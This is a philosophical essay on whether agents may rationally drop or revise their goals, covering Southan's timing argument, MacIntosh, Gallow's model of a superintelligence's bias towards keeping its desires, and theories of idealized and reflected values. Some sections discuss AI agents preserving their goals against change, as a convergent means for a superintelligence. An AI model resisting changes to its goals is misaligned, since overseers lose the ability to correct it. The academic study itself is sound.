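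The step from "at no moment" to "not irrational" is also open to doubt. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose a woman wants to write a book but always slightly prefers to listen to the radio a little longer. No single minute of listening ruins the book, but if she always follows her preference, she will never write it. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum argues that an agent with such an end may sometimes pass over the option it most prefers, and must do so some of the time. Even if he is right, this does not show that giving up a goal is irrational, because the woman wants to write the book throughout, whereas an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it.

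### What does the agent's goal count as a failure?

Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. A reader calculated that she should keep the goal if she wants to refuse cake as few times as possible, since keeping it leads to no refusals and giving it up leads to one. Southan replied that she has no failures either way, since eating cake is no longer her goal when she declines the slice.

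This way of counting suits a goal that applies only while one has it. Someone who wants to finish a crossword may not mind if she loses interest and leaves it incomplete. The second rule would also let her give up that goal, because her present self would not mind the crossword being unfinished in a future where she no longer cared. But the manager wants the plants to survive, and they will die whether or not she still cares. Southan's count gives the right answer about her only if her goal is that the plants survive for as long as she cares about them.

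Several readers thought the argument applied only to myopic agents, which care about nothing beyond the present step. One reader imagined an agent choosing between two actions that each make ten paperclips, one of which also changes its goal to making cakes. If the agent cares only about the present step, it is indifferent. If it cares about all the paperclips it will ever make, it will reject the action that changes its goal. Another reader noted that looking just two steps ahead is usually enough to give an agent a reason to keep its goal, unless the new goal would lead to an equally good second step. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone loses nothing by dropping the ban on killing if killing couldn't help it make more paperclips at the second step.

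Southan replied that myopia is irrelevant, because he is asking what instrumental rationality forbids, not what an agent with a given utility function will do. The manager, for example, can foresee the loss of the plants, and the first rule still permits her to change her goal. But in many arguments about AI, a rational agent is by definition one that follows the second rule, as with the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues define. Such an agent would be making a mistake by its own standard if it gave up a goal that it could have served by keeping. Anyone defending the timing argument here has to deny that rationality requires an agent to maximize its current utility over the whole future.

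A reader also suggested that the paper had rediscovered Everitt and colleagues' theorem about hedonistic agents, which change their utility functions so that they are always fully satisfied. Southan disagreed, because his agent need not gain any satisfaction by dropping a goal. He claims only that dropping the goal leaves the agent with no unsatisfied goal.

Another objection is that if having a goal includes a desire that moves the agent to bring about some outcome, that desire will oppose any decision that would prevent that outcome. A man who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, does not seem to have much of a goal. Southan defines a goal only as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and he agreed that he needed to say more about this. The objection explains why an agent would seldom drop its goals, but it does not show that dropping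 them is irrational unless desiring something also gives the agent a reason to go on desiring it.

### Which moment's preferences count?

Sobel (1990), in *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason*, notes that decision theorists disagree about a more general form of this question, which is whether the beliefs and preferences relevant to an action's rationality are those the agent has just before the action or those it has at the time of the action. The two sets of preferences are the same for most actions, but giving up a goal changes the preferences by which one might judge it. The manager's change of goal goes against the preferences she has just before it, but if the change is complete at the time of the action, it accords with the preferences she has then.

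Sobel also contrasts actions that maximize expected utility with actions that would be stable to decide on, roughly meaning that the agent would not want to reverse the decision after making it. Stability does not settle the manager's case, because she will be glad of her choice whether she keeps her concern for species or replaces it.

MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, tries to work out when an agent's existing values permit, require or forbid new ones. He calls this a "rational kinematics of values". He starts from David Hume's view that having a desire gives one a reason to do whatever one thinks will bring about its object. Since having a value can itself affect whether one gets what one values, MacIntosh applies the same test to keeping it:

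- If keeping a value best promotes its object, the agent must keep it.
- If replacing the value best promotes its object, the agent must replace it.
- If neither makes any difference, the agent may do either.

A value usually affects the world only through the actions of the agent that has it, so the agent must keep it. But if a man wants to be attractive to women, and women find men with this desire unattractive, he should drop the desire, because dropping it makes him more likely to get what he now wants. MacIntosh's example of a free choice is a person who likes collecting peaches. When peaches become extinct and his collection rots, keeping the desire can no longer get him any peaches, so he may decide that he wants to be a philosopher instead.

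An agent with no values may start with any values. Once its values are consistent, any later change must pass the test of the values it holds at the time. On Monday, therefore, the rules forbid the manager to give up her concern for species.

MacIntosh reaches this conclusion even though he agrees with Southan and colleagues that a value can justify an action only while the agent has it. He considers the objection that an old value cannot make a new one rational, because the old value is gone once the agent has the new one. He answers that a value can justify itself from moment to moment, since having it makes the valued outcome more likely. But the manager's concern for animals could justify itself in this way on Tuesday, so the case against her depends on what she does on Monday, while she still cares about the number of species.

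MacIntosh is less clear about what she should do on Tuesday if she has already made the forbidden change. He generally holds that an agent should act on its present values, which would mean caring for the goats. But in a footnote he considers the view that an agent should, if it can, keep serving the last values it held rationally. On that view, the manager would have to shoot the goats even though she no longer wants to. He leaves the matter open, partly because people acquire many desires just by growing up. He calls such a change non-rational rather than irrational when it is inevitable, since no one can have a duty to avoid what she cannot avoid.

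MacIntosh also disagrees with David Schmidtz about when an agent should change its values to influence its own behaviour. Schmidtz imagines someone who wants only to survive but grows bored with this aim and becomes careless about predators. She takes up the further goal of raising children, which gives her a reason to stay alive, although she might one day die to save them. MacIntosh thinks this might help her, but only because she is already irrational. If she were fully rational, her desire to survive would motivate her enough. His own cases of required change usually involve other people who respond to the agent's values, as Alice did in the example from Miller and colleagues. Actual people do get bored with things they care about, so for them Schmidtz's reason for acquiring a new goal may be just as good.

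MacIntosh's main opponent is Thomas Nagel, who holds that an action is rational only if it aims at something good, and that what is good does not depend on who is acting or when. If a variety of species is good in this way, the manager has a reason to protect it whatever she prefers at either moment. MacIntosh objects with a case from Gregory Kavka. A leader wants to minimize harm, but can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely coming to want to retaliate, even though retaliation would be pointless if the attack came. The leader has a reason to acquire this desire, because preventing the attack is good, and a reason not to have it, because retaliation is bad. MacIntosh concludes that a timeless standard leads to contradictory advice.

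As MacIntosh acknowledges, most philosophers would say that the leader has a good reason to acquire an irrational desire, and there is no contradiction in that. He replies that on Nagel's theory one needs a desire in order to act, so a duty to bring about good things includes a duty to desire them. The leader would then have a duty both to keep the desire for good outcomes and to replace it. But a theory that evaluated desires only by the results of having them would avoid this conflict without letting the standard of goodness change.

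### How often would random goals favour preservation?

Under the second rule, whether an agent should keep its goals depends on what they are and what choices it faces. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what we should expect if we know nothing about them. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Her utility function, *D*, assigns a number to each way the world might turn out. Gallow treats these numbers as random, under three conditions:

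1. The expected number is the same for every world.
2. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above this average as below it.
3. Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for others.

Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that for any two acts in a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one. A critic objected online that single decisions are irrelevant because the convergence thesis is about agents improving their position for later. Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions.

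In his desire-preservation sequence, Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about the prizes. Half the time she prefers *a*, and she is indifferent between keeping and changing her desires because she gets *a* either way. The other half of the time she prefers *b* and so keeps her desires, which means she never has a reason to change them.

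Gallow also lets Sia care about whether her desires have changed, so that getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones are different worlds. She then compares

value of changing = *D*(change, *a*)

value of keeping = the larger of *D*(keep, *a*) and *D*(keep, *b*).

If Sia keeps her desires, she gets the larger of two random numbers, but if she changes them, she gets only one. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If all the numbers come from the same distribution, each of the three is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 2/3. With ten prizes instead of two, and new desires that would still lead her to choose one particular prize, it would be 10/11. The strength of the bias therefore depends on how many options she would have later.

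The third condition probably understates the bias for many agents. Under that condition, getting *a* with old desires and getting *a* with new ones are no more alike than any other two outcomes. But an agent that wants paperclips will usually value them about equally in both cases, which brings it closer to the version in which Sia never has a reason to change.

But the bias does not hold in every decision. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia must repeatedly choose between two buttons, and she wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left one again. She cannot press the left button without changing her desires, so the best way to satisfy her present desires is to do something that changes them.

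Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means. But he has no way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face, so he says only that keeping desires is more likely than changing them in a great many decisions. This supports the claim that goal preservation is usually useful, which Southan accepts. It does not answer the timing problem, because Gallow assumes that Sia judges the whole future by her current desires. The desires of actual agents are also not random, and Gallow thinks that predicting what future AI systems will do requires empirical work on which desires, if any, they are likely to have.

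## Why might the goals reached on reflection have authority?

An agent's goals, present or future, may come from ignorance or muddled thinking. Many philosophers therefore hold that an agent should follow the desires it would have if it knew more and reasoned better. In a standard example, from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin.

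Williams argues that an agent has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from motives he already has, which include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires. Suppose a man who wants gin drinks petrol because he believes it is gin. His desire and his false belief explain what he did, and he acted rationally relative to that belief. But he had no reason to drink the petrol, although he thought he did. Williams concludes that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action would help satisfy it. Both conditions apply here. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he believes it is gin, and he is wrong to think that drinking it would satisfy his desire for gin.

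When learning the truth changes only an agent's means, someone who judges actions by the agent's current goals can accept the correction. Letting reflected goals overrule current ones also requires a justification for correcting what the agent wants for its own sake.

Williams thinks deliberation can do more than find means to an end. Someone who deliberates may work out how to fit two plans into one week, decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her, or settle what would make an evening entertaining. She may also picture a result in more detail and stop wanting it, or picture something new and begin to want it. But she has to start from motives she already has. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation could lead him from his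 own motives to enlisting, on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist.

Even when imagining something changes what a person wants, the change may affect only a means. For example, a woman might want to live alone on an island for the peace and quiet until she pictures the winters there. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) describes a similar approach by Donald Hubin. When someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

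Hubin's approach does not explain every change in goals. After watching the goats for a month, the manager of the nature reserve might come to care about each animal for its own sake and care less about the number of species. This could happen even if she had made no mistake about how to keep that number high. Anyone who thinks she should follow her new concern has to explain why a month of watching goats makes it a better guide than her old concern.

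### Four ways to improve an agent

The idea that informed preferences have special authority goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. As Sobel explains, Mill thought that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her. Later philosophers developed this into full-information accounts, based on what an agent would want if she knew all the relevant facts and what each option would be like. These philosophers disagree about which improvements to the agent matter.

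Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A man who hoards food because he went hungry as a child might lose the urge if he often reminded himself that the shops would be open tomorrow. If so, his desire is irrational. The test depends only on whether the desire would survive this exposure, so even a very strange desire can pass.

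Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) imagines a version of the agent who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasons without error. On this account, a person's good is what this improved self would want her actual self to want. Railton chose it because he thought a person's good has to appeal to her in some way and should not be "intolerably alienating" to her.

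David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) idealizes the agent less. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he did not crave it does not value the drug. He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. The agent needs an accurate sense of what the thing would be like, but need not know every fact.

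In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) restates and partly withdraws the theory of his 1994 book, which based reasons on the desires an agent would have if nobody could find fault with them by reasoning. Such an agent has no ignorance or false beliefs about means, and her desires are suitably general and together as coherent and unified as possible. Smith counts a mismatch between feeling and motivation as incoherent. If the manager is pleased, for the goats' sake, when she imagines them living well, she should also be disposed to help them live well. This gives one reason to correct a goal that involves no mistake about means. But, as with circular preferences, she could also remove the conflict by ceasing to be pleased.

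Smith had also required that all ideal reasoners share the same desires, because otherwise what is desirable would vary arbitrarily from one agent to another. He now thinks his argument that they would share them was circular, because he could not find a way to identify the reasoners who start from credible premises without first assuming which things are desirable.

Railton's account is about what is good for a person, while Smith's is about what she has reason to do. A mother may have good reason to give up her own good for her child's, and accounts of well-being often exclude some informed desires to allow for such sacrifices. So an account of a person's good doesn't settle which of her actions are rational. But Sobel thinks his defence of informed desires in accounts of well-being also works for accounts of reasons.

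### Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

If an agent's ideal self determines what she has reason to do, her reasons might depend on what that self would do in her place or on what it would want her to do. Smith illustrates the difference with a case he adapted from Gary Watson, and *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) discusses it at length. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her fully rational self would walk over and shake the opponent's hand. But if the actual player walked over, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent. Her rational self, knowing this, would want her to leave the court and calm down.

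On the example model, which Tubert calls the exemplar model, the player has a reason to walk over, because that is what her rational self would do. On the advice model, she has a reason to leave, which is the more sensible answer because the adviser takes her actual faults into account.

The example model goes wrong here because it commits what Robert Shope (1978) named the conditional fallacy. This is the mistake of explaining a fact about something by what would be true of it under some condition, when meeting that condition would change that fact. On the example model, I have a reason to look for my keys only if I would look for them when fully informed. A fully informed version of me would know where the keys are and have no need to look. The model therefore implies that I have no reason to look for them, but I do have one, because I don't know where they are.

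The fallacy matters especially for reasons to reflect. The reserve manager's fully reflected self has finished reflecting, so in her place it would keep the goats without first spending a month watching them to find out what it cared about. If the manager had reason to do only what this self would do, she would have no reason to reflect, however unsure she was of her goals. But an adviser who knew she was unsure might want her to reflect.

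The adviser might also want the manager to skip the reflection and keep the goats straight away, since it already knows how the reflection would turn out. Reflection is the better advice if she could not bring herself to keep them, or would look after them badly, unless she first came to care about them. Her reason to reflect then comes from her limitations, just as the squash player's reason to leave comes from her temper. If she tends to reason badly, or if the burdens of reflecting would outweigh the benefits, the adviser might want her not to reflect. She cannot consult this imaginary adviser, so she may have a reason without knowing it. Williams allows for this, since an agent may not know a fact that bears on what she wants.

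Smith gives an example in which good advice depends on how painful it is to follow. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, but the chocolate is in front of him, and he can resist it only through painful self-control. His ideal self would eat the apple without a struggle. But it would advise him to eat the apple only if the extra pleasure outweighed the pain of resisting the chocolate.

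Johnson defends the example model in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (1997). He argues that it can accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that connecting reasons only to advice loses their connection to motivation. Sobel (2001) makes a related objection. Williams thought that a reason must be able to explain someone's action, but the squash player's temper may not be able to explain her leaving the court. The actual player may be too angry to think about her temper, and her rational self is not angry.

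Tubert answers that it is enough if the player could leave for this reason in the same circumstances, even if she doesn't. This is plausible, since a furious player might notice how tightly she is gripping the racquet and walk off. But this answer limits what the adviser can recommend. Tubert thinks an adviser must consider which facts the agent can respond to, just as we wouldn't advise a friend to fly to work by flapping her wings. If nothing could make the manager respond to the suffering of goats, that suffering would give her no reason to spare them.

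Whether the advice model favours reflected goals depends on which of the agent's desires the adviser treats as part of her circumstances. Tubert argues that the adviser must hold fixed the desires that do not depend on other desires. Someone may simply wake up wanting a day at the beach. An adviser can correct her desire to take the number 5 bus if that bus goes elsewhere, but must take her desire for the beach as given. The manager's concern for the number of species is the same kind of desire, so Tubert's adviser would recommend shooting the goats, while an adviser who spoke from the manager's reflected goals would recommend keeping them. Tubert's proposal gives the agent better means to her current goals. Anyone who thinks the other adviser has more authority must also defend the change of goals.

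### Why improve desires if nothing makes them correct?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges anyone who bases reasons or values on an agent's desires but then replaces her actual desires with improved ones. Sobel summarises the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. We might clean a watch or check its battery before relying on it, because we want it to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct, and changing the battery could not make the watch more accurate.

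The philosophers Enoch criticises are subjectivists, who hold that things are good for an agent, or give her reasons, because of her desires. If nothing is good for the manager independently of her desires, improving them cannot make them a more accurate guide to what is good for her. If something is good for her independently of them, reflection may help her discover it. But then her reflected goals have authority because they are correct, and would have none if reflection led her to the wrong goals.

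An idealizer might reply that improved desires give more plausible verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but objects that many different theories could give the same verdicts, and that choosing improvements to get the answers one wants is ad hoc. He thinks actual desires have a natural claim to authority on a subjectivist view but give bad verdicts. Sobel doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because hardly anyone can know what a fully informed person would want.

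Another reply appeals to how people make decisions. Lewis points out that when we are unsure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully and trust the resulting desires more. Enoch thinks we do this because ordinary people believe they are discovering something that doesn't depend on their desires, even if they are wrong. A subjectivist could agree that people hold this mistaken belief and propose a revised idea of value that keeps the practice without it. Enoch admits that his argument does not defeat this proposal, and Jurjako's *Normative Reasons* also presents a revisionary approach as one way to justify idealization. This would make idealization consistent with subjectivism, but someone asked to give up her current goals may still wonder why she should adopt the revised idea.

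A comparison with colour weakens Enoch's argument from the watch. Suppose an object is red because it looks red to ordinary people in daylight. Its colour then depends on how people respond to it, but we can still ignore how it looks under a green lamp. Similarly, a subjectivist might ignore desires people have when drunk or misinformed. The comparison gives less support to unlimited reflection, though, because daylight is an ordinary condition, and we don't think an object's true colour is the one it would have for a being with unlimited eyesight.

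### Sobel's perfect forecast

Sobel argues that we give an agent more information so that she can see accurately what each option would be like, a justification he thinks Enoch overlooked. He borrows the term "perfect forecast" from Henry Sidgwick, who meant it to include how an option would feel as well as the facts about it. There are facts about what an option would be like even if there are no independent facts about which option is best. Someone who gives authority to informed goals can therefore aim at accuracy without assuming an independent standard of value.

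His example is a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case the first sample tastes of toothpaste. They need not know which flavour should win. The precautions make sense because they let her taste each flavour as it is, and her favourite is then whichever she likes best.

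Sobel also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Her desire is a response to the marriage as she imagines it. If she would lose the desire once she understood what the marriage would be like, Sobel thinks that in a sense she does not really want it. He argues that a subjectivist has good reason to favour desires that respond to what their objects are actually like.

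This is a good answer to Enoch where an agent is ignorant of what an option involves. But the ice cream case may again correct only a means, since the taster wanted all along to find a flavour she would enjoy. Sobel acknowledges this objection but replies that Enoch cannot rely on it, because Enoch demands a special justification even for favouring desires for ends over desires for means. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but other critics can still say that the ice cream case corrects no goals.

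The argument can support the manager's reflected goals if reflection changes them by showing her something about her options, such as how a wounded goat dies. It gives less support if she already understood this and her goals changed only because reflection made them more general or more unified, since her forecast would be no better than before. Learning what something is like can also affect a desire without making it a better guide. A person who vividly and accurately pictures the digestion of her dinner may lose her appetite, but she has not discovered that the meal is bad. Sobel himself had earlier doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of every possible life. For instance, an agent who had already experienced many kisses could not find out what a first kiss would be like.

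Sobel considers a different justification, that a person who forms her desires in light of the truth is more rational. He sets it aside because it does not fit the theories of Williams and Lewis, who do not require agents to know every fact. It also needs a further step, because if desires cannot be true or false, an agent who gains true beliefs has better beliefs but does not necessarily form better desires from them.

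Sobel also rejects Enoch's claim that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default. Enoch argues that if someone's good must suit or engage her, it should connect to her as she is. Sobel replies that we often don't feel alienated from what we would want if we knew more. For example, it would be strange for a visitor to a town to refuse to ask local people which restaurants are good because their answers might give her unfamiliar desires. People also sometimes disown desires they actually have. Enoch maintains his challenge in his answer to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The restaurant case shows that some informed desires are easy to accept, but a person may find others harder to recognise as her own, especially if they would lead her to oppose what she now cares about most.

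### Authority from agency or from the agent's own approval

Smith replaced his earlier theory with one that starts from what an agent is. He observes that some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A parasite, for example, is good as a parasite if it gets nourishment from its host. An agent uses beliefs about means to satisfy its desires, and Smith holds that the best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do in any situation.

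Conflicting desires can make an agent less reliable. The manager might want something today that requires her to ruin her chances of getting what she will want next year. Smith therefore thinks an ideal agent wants to keep her abilities to learn about means and to satisfy her desires, and wants not to interfere with her own later use of them. Because other people can also interfere, he thinks ideal agents want all agents to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them, except where satisfying a desire would itself require interfering with others. On this view, someone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism even if her other desires are perfectly coherent.

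If Smith is right, some goals have authority over every agent, including those who do not currently have them. But it is unclear why the standard for being a good agent should give anyone a reason to meet it. A tapeworm that feeds poorly is a poor parasite, but that alone does not give it a reason to feed better. Reliability also cannot be the only test, since people would be perfectly reliable if they always had most reason to do whatever they did. Smith does require a good theory to explain as much as its rivals, so his argument depends heavily on that requirement. Even if his argument succeeds, it supports only a few very general goals. It does not show that the manager should value goats over rare plants just because ideal reflection would lead her to.

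Reflected goals might instead get their authority from the agent's current attitudes. Sobel mentions Williams's suggestion that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being informed about the facts. On Connie Rosati's account, a person's good depends on what she would want under conditions that she herself finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. Suppose the manager wants her work to be guided by whatever she would care about after getting to know the animals well. Her current goals then give her a reason to follow her reflected ones, even if she doesn't believe that reflection would reveal an independent truth.

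This answers Enoch's question only for agents who approve of the idealization. An agent that wants only paperclips would welcome better information about how to make them, but it might not want to be guided by what it would want after a different kind of reflection. Even the manager's approval could be conditional. If she learned that getting to know the goats would lead her to let the rare plants die out, she might accept this as a discovery about what matters to her, or she might decide that she had trusted the wrong process.

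## Would unlimited reflection settle on one set of goals?

An agent can follow its reflected goals only if reflection leads to a definite set of goals. If the manager of the nature reserve read, argued and watched goats forever, her goals might settle down or keep changing. They might also settle differently depending on which book she read first.

### Reflection as repeated revision

We can model reflection as a series of steps. Let *U*(*n*) be the agent's utility function after *n* steps, and let *e*(*n*) be the argument or experience it meets next. A revision rule *R* then produces the next utility function:

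*U*(*n*+1) = *R*(*U*(*n*), *e*(*n*)).

Suppose the manager gives a weight *w* to the number of species and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to the welfare of individual animals. If each month of reflection moves *w* halfway towards 0.4, a manager who starts at 1 goes to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and keeps getting closer to 0.4, as does a manager who starts at 0. The weight 0.4 is a fixed point, which means that further reflection leaves goals with that weight unchanged.

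Under other rules, her goals never settle. If she feels guilty each month about whatever she has been neglecting, so that *w* becomes 1 − *w*, then *w* may alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Her goals may also drift. Each year's reading might give her something new to value, such as soils or rivers, and reduce the weight of everything she already valued by a tenth. Her original concerns would then fade towards nothing, and so would each later one. In both cases, "the goals she would hold after unlimited reflection" does not refer to anything.

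There can also be several fixed points, and one agent may be able to reach more than one of them. Suppose the manager starts with a weight of 0.8 on species and 0.2 on welfare, and will hear two arguments:

- **The simplicity argument** says that a concern with less than a quarter of the total weight is a passing sentiment, and that she should drop it.
- **The severity argument** says that anyone who cares about animal suffering at all should care in proportion to how bad it is. It raises the weight on welfare to 0.7 if she gives welfare any weight, but does not move her if she gives it none.

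As before, shooting the goats scores 10 for species and 2 for welfare, caring for them scores 4 and 9, and limiting births scores 7 for both. The results are as follows.

| Arguments heard | Weight on species | Weight on welfare | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | Shoot the goats (8.4) |
| Simplicity, then severity | 1 | 0 | Shoot the goats (10) |
| Severity, then simplicity | 0.3 | 0.7 | Care for the goats (7.5) |

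If she hears the simplicity argument first, she drops the concern for welfare that the severity argument relies on. If she hears the severity argument first, that concern becomes too strong for the simplicity argument to remove. Hearing both arguments again would change nothing. She could instead hear both before revising anything, but her final goals would then depend on whether she chose to measure her concern for welfare before or after allowing for how bad the suffering is.

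In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2022) develops a more general model in which a person revises her whole outlook, including her standards for judging outlooks. An outlook is accessible to her if she could reach it through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards she holds just before making it.

Gamester calls a person's outlook a stable-point for a judgement if it and every outlook accessible from it contain the judgement. It is a stable-point for lacking the judgement if neither it nor any outlook accessible from it contains the judgement. It is an unstable-point if, however far the person improves, some further improvement would change her mind again. By definition, a person who does not start at an unstable-point can reach an outlook from which no further improvement would change her mind about the judgement, and that outlook is a stable-point of one kind or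 the other.

But the manager may be able to reach a stable-point either way. She could approve of every revision and still end up sure that she should shoot the goats or sure that she shouldn't, depending on the order of the revisions. A stable-point for one judgement also doesn't guarantee a fixed point for all her goals. She might settle her view on goats permanently but keep changing her mind about wolves.

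### Coherent goals that survive unchanged

The two arguments can change the manager's mind because she has more than one concern and hasn't settled how they fit together. An agent with a single coherent goal may find nothing to revise. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* uses its title term for a feature that can take several forms, where an agent will want to keep whichever form it has. Goals are the main example, since Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer would each refuse to adopt the other's goals.

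Arbital contrasts such features with faults that a self-improving machine would probably correct without special effort, such as losing to people at poker or failing to understand general relativity. The machine has a reason to correct these faults because they can interfere with many different goals. More knowledge gives it no reason to stop wanting paperclips, since wanting them does not interfere with making them. Some ways of making decisions may also survive self-improvement, as may an agent's prior probabilities, meaning how likely it thinks things are before it sees any evidence. If those probabilities lead it to pay strangers who make absurd threats, it may keep paying no matter how much else it learns.

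Two agents can therefore know all the same facts, reason without error and still want different things. For their goals to converge, reflection would have to give at least one of them a goal it could not derive from its existing goals. A powerful experience might produce such a goal, but an agent that foresaw this effect would usually have reason to avoid the experience.

In the discussion on Arbital, one reader suggested that designers could build a system that defers to what humans would endorse on reflection, instead of choosing every such feature correctly themselves. Even if that worked, the designers would still depend on human reflection reaching a definite answer.

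### Could one person take in all the facts?

Philosophers who rely on full information hope that the facts will largely determine which goals an agent ends up with. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, for example, exposes the agent vividly to the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same fact can be presented in different ways, which may affect desires differently. The manager could watch a close-up film of one goat dying or a time-lapse film of a hillside losing its orchids, or she could read both facts in a table. Asking for the most vivid version does not help her choose between the films, since both are vivid. She could watch both, but the order might affect what she ends up wanting.

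There is a further problem when the facts are about what whole lives are like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that the full-information approach to well-being is unworkable. His argument, which the blogger gwern reconstructs in *Against utilitarianism*, considers how a fully informed adviser could learn what each possible life is like:

1. She could learn about a life without living it. But some experiences reveal things that no description conveys.
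2. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But her memories would change the later lives. If a shepherd is content partly because he has never seen a city, someone who remembers ten cities cannot find out what his contentment is like.
3. She could live each life without remembering the others. But she would then judge each life from inside it, and her judgements might conflict. Even if she later recovered all her memories, she would need some way to weigh them.

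Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader conclusion that the limitations this approach removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If Sobel is right, an adviser without those limitations may value things quite differently from the person she advises.

Rosati (1995) also asks whether anyone can evaluate possible lives except from the standpoint of one of them. She argues that fully appreciating a life takes the temperament and concerns that go with it, and that no one can have the temperaments for all lives at once. A cautious person and a reckless one would experience climbing a mountain differently despite knowing the same facts about it. Even if an adviser could understand all these lives, she might have lost touch with the person she was advising. A review of Rosati's paper in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service gives the example of someone who freely points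 out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathize with the friends to understand the discomfort this causes. But if the person being advised lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her.

Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about who she wants to be are among her motives, so a change in her other motives can bring her closer to something she already wants. He also argues that a good enough memory would let her appreciate different points of view. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis discussed by gwern, replies that an adviser can assess a life without taking up its point of view, because knowing what something is like is not itself a judgement of its value. Stephen Campbell, also in a 2006 thesis, suggests comparing the lives in pairs and giving them points. The ranking would be rough, like our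 rankings of ice cream flavours, but could still be accurate.

One reader of *Against utilitarianism* offered a simpler reply. In the reader's example, Alice spends her one day of life reading a good book, while angry baboons spend the day beating up Bob. The reader argued that anyone can see Alice's life is better, so people can judge lives. The answer was that we can also see that some simple computer programs will stop, although no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Sobel's argument allows easy comparisons but threatens the claim that there is a correct ranking of all lives, including lives that people who had lived them would rank differently.

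Gwern rejects the assumption that an ideal adviser must never err, because any serious moral theory will face some question that no one can answer. Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the criticisms. Requiring less makes the idealization more realistic, but there are many ways to improve an agent modestly. For example, the manager could spend a year among goats or a year among botanists, and neither would make her fully informed.

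### Carlsmith on the choice of procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks what could make one of these procedures the right one. He examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that something is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization. This had been roughly his own best guess, but he doubts that idealization provides a single authoritative standard of value. He still thinks people can be wrong about how to get what they value.

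Joe Carlsmith's main example is a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" wants a universe full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. The patterns are probably not conscious, and he can explain their appeal only by loosely comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The actual Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether it would have shown him something precious or given him alien values.

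A less exotic example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. Which view is right depends on whether her idealization should include reading the novel. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide this.

We might look for a procedure that is best whatever the agent's attitudes are. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, because an agent who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But he thinks information alone doesn't determine how she should settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, or how much weight she should give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. A scientist can favour simple theories because they have often proved true, but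 the agent can't favour simple principles for the same reason, because on this view there is no independent truth about value.

We could instead use whichever reflection procedure the agent now favours. But she may have no settled preference, or her preference may depend on the weather and what she had for breakfast. It is also unclear why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes. Suppose Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she did not want this. Many idealizers would remove the cruel desire and keep the wish, although both are desires. And if an agent's current choice of procedure settles what is valuable, she can't choose the wrong procedure, even if she chooses to stare at pixels that will scramble her values.

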